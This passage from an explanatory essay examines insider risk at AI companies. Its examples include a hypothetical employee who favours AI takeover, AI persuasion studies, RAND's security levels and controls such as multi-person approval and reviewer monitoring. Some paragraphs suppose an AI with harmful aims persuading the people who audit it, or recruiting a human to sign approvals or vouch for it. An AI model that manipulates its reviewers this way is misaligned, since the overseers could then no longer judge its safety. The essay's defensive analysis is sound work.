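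The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months after the policy discussions, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect on donations was undetectable after about four and a half months. A spy has to stay persuaded for years, which is one reason handlers keep in touch. Dana's assistant would talk to her every day, but nobody has yet shown whether repeated conversations would sustain or strengthen the effect.

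The experiments are more relevant to lenient judgements than to theft, because moving someone several points on an agreement scale resembles changing how worrying a reviewer finds a test result. Hackenburg and colleagues mention that an AI with harmful aims could sway the people who audit it, though they did not test this. A reviewer swayed in this way would not need to hold the succession view or know that they were helping anyone.

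The AI systems in the study seem to have won by supplying more information. Their replies averaged 294 words, compared with 54 for the human debaters. When the researchers limited the AI systems to human length and speed, they did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and participants were bad at telling them apart. A company could therefore limit how much a model can argue its own case to the person assessing it, and have someone else check its factual claims. Nobody has tested whether this would help in a real safety review.

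An AI system with wide access may have little use for a human recruit. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that coding assistants with access to a company's whole codebase could reveal restricted material to unauthorised staff. A system that can read and change the files it needs would take an unnecessary risk by confiding in a person. It would need a human mainly for things it could not do itself, such as signing an approval or vouching for its good behaviour.

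### What RAND recommends about insiders

RAND sets out five security levels for model weights, each meant to stop more capable attackers. The second level leaves insiders out, although RAND calls them "one of the biggest risks" for a company at that stage. The third is the first designed to stop them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use the same five levels for know-how. These are some of the measures most relevant to insiders:

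| Level | RAND on model weights | Brass-Gershovich and colleagues on know-how |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Logs of sensitive interactions with the weights | Sharing only with teams that need to know; protection for whistleblowers; exit procedures for leavers |
| 3 | Fewer people with access; more than one person's approval for sensitive actions; an insider-threat programme | Formal compartments; screening of new hires; software that flags unusual behaviour |
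| 4 | A more advanced insider programme; occasional tests of employees' integrity | Two people present for access to the most sensitive material; compulsory holidays and job rotation; reporting of relationships |
| 5 | Supervised access for everyone | Work only at approved, isolated sites |

Compulsory holidays appear in the list because problems may come to light when the person who normally does a job is away.

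Both reports include ideology as a motive. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues mention employees "serving a cause", cite Montes as an example, and add that former employees may share what they know for ideological reasons. But the reports' main measures mostly concern people's access and behaviour. None explicitly tests opinions, although a company could add such a test when it screens new hires.

Each level is more burdensome than the last. At the third, staff begin to notice restrictions on how they work. At the fourth, the company limits their foreign travel, reviews their publications and sets rules for their social media. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect these measures to change how the whole organisation operates. RAND did not think anyone could reach the fifth level in 2024.

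It is hard to tell how far AI companies have gone. In 2024, RAND found that the voluntary safety policies published by companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI did not yet contain concrete plans for security measures. It also accepted that companies cannot responsibly disclose everything about their defences. In *Security*, a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, the speaker estimated that most leading companies were finishing the second level and moving towards the third. She stressed that this was her own estimate and that the information was not public. If she was right, those companies were between a standard that does not address insiders and one that is meant to stop them, though some may have advanced since.

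Even a company that met the highest level would not have dealt with every danger discussed here. RAND's first report covers only the theft or copying of weights, not sabotage. The second is about people acquiring know-how without permission. Neither set of levels is designed to catch a reviewer who judges a test result too leniently.

### Acting on beliefs or limiting what one person can do

Employers who treat the succession view as a risk might dismiss people who hold it, refuse to hire them or watch them more closely. All three measures would mostly affect people who would never harm their employer, because betrayal is so rare even among those who share a cause. They would also miss thieves who want money, saboteurs who hate AI and people who hold the succession view but don't say so.

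Limiting what anyone can do alone works whatever the person's motive. If reading the weights requires a second person's approval, Dana cannot take them by herself for a cause, for cash or under threat. RAND notes that measures against insiders also help stop outsiders who have taken over an employee's account or device. The main weakness is that two people may work together, as the members of John Walker's ring did, so the company should assign the second approver rather than let Dana choose one. The main drawback is that work slows down. RAND suggests reducing the delay with software that lets researchers use a model but not copy its weights.

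The same principle can limit the harm from a lenient judgement. Suppose three people review each release and two must approve it. If Dana always approves, her vote decides the outcome only when the other two disagree. Requiring all three to approve would prevent Dana and one ally from approving a release on their own, but it would also let a single reviewer who opposes AI altogether block every release. Either rule works only if the reviewers form their opinions separately, rather than relying on Dana's summary.

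Monitoring behaviour is better at detecting theft than poor judgement, because copying files leaves a record. It may still help with judgement when there are enough decisions to compare. Suppose reviewers normally pass 60% of borderline results. If Dana passes five in a row, this means little, since a typical reviewer would do so about 8% of the time. If she passes 19 out of 20, her manager should ask why, since a typical reviewer would pass at least that many only about once in 1,900 sets of 20. She may have had easier cases, or she may be right and the others too strict. Close monitoring can also make staff resentful, and so more likely to betray the organisation.

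A channel for dissent gives people an alternative to leaking or sabotage. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues put whistleblower protection at the second level, where they think many measures are cheap for the security they provide. The channel would help someone who thinks the company has hidden a dangerous test result, and perhaps someone who thinks it is mistreating a model. It would do less for a person who wants AI to take control against the public's wishes, because no reasonable employer could give them what they want. But Dana's colleagues could use the channel to report that she keeps explaining away bad results, and this may be the main way it guards against lenient judgement.

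Beliefs may still matter for the few people who judge whether a model is safe. A company can reasonably ask all of them whether they accept the standard they would apply, and whether they would delay a release that failed it. These questions concern how they will do the job, and someone who favours AI succession can honestly answer yes to both. Anyone who answers no to either should not have the role, whatever their reason. Someone could lie, so the company would still need other reviewers.

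None of these precautions works well if the person at the top wants AI to take over and can overrule everyone else. A chief executive can replace the reviewers, relax the rule on approvals and decide who reads the complaints. Effective limits would then have to come from people the executive cannot dismiss, such as an independent board, an outside auditor or a government regulator.
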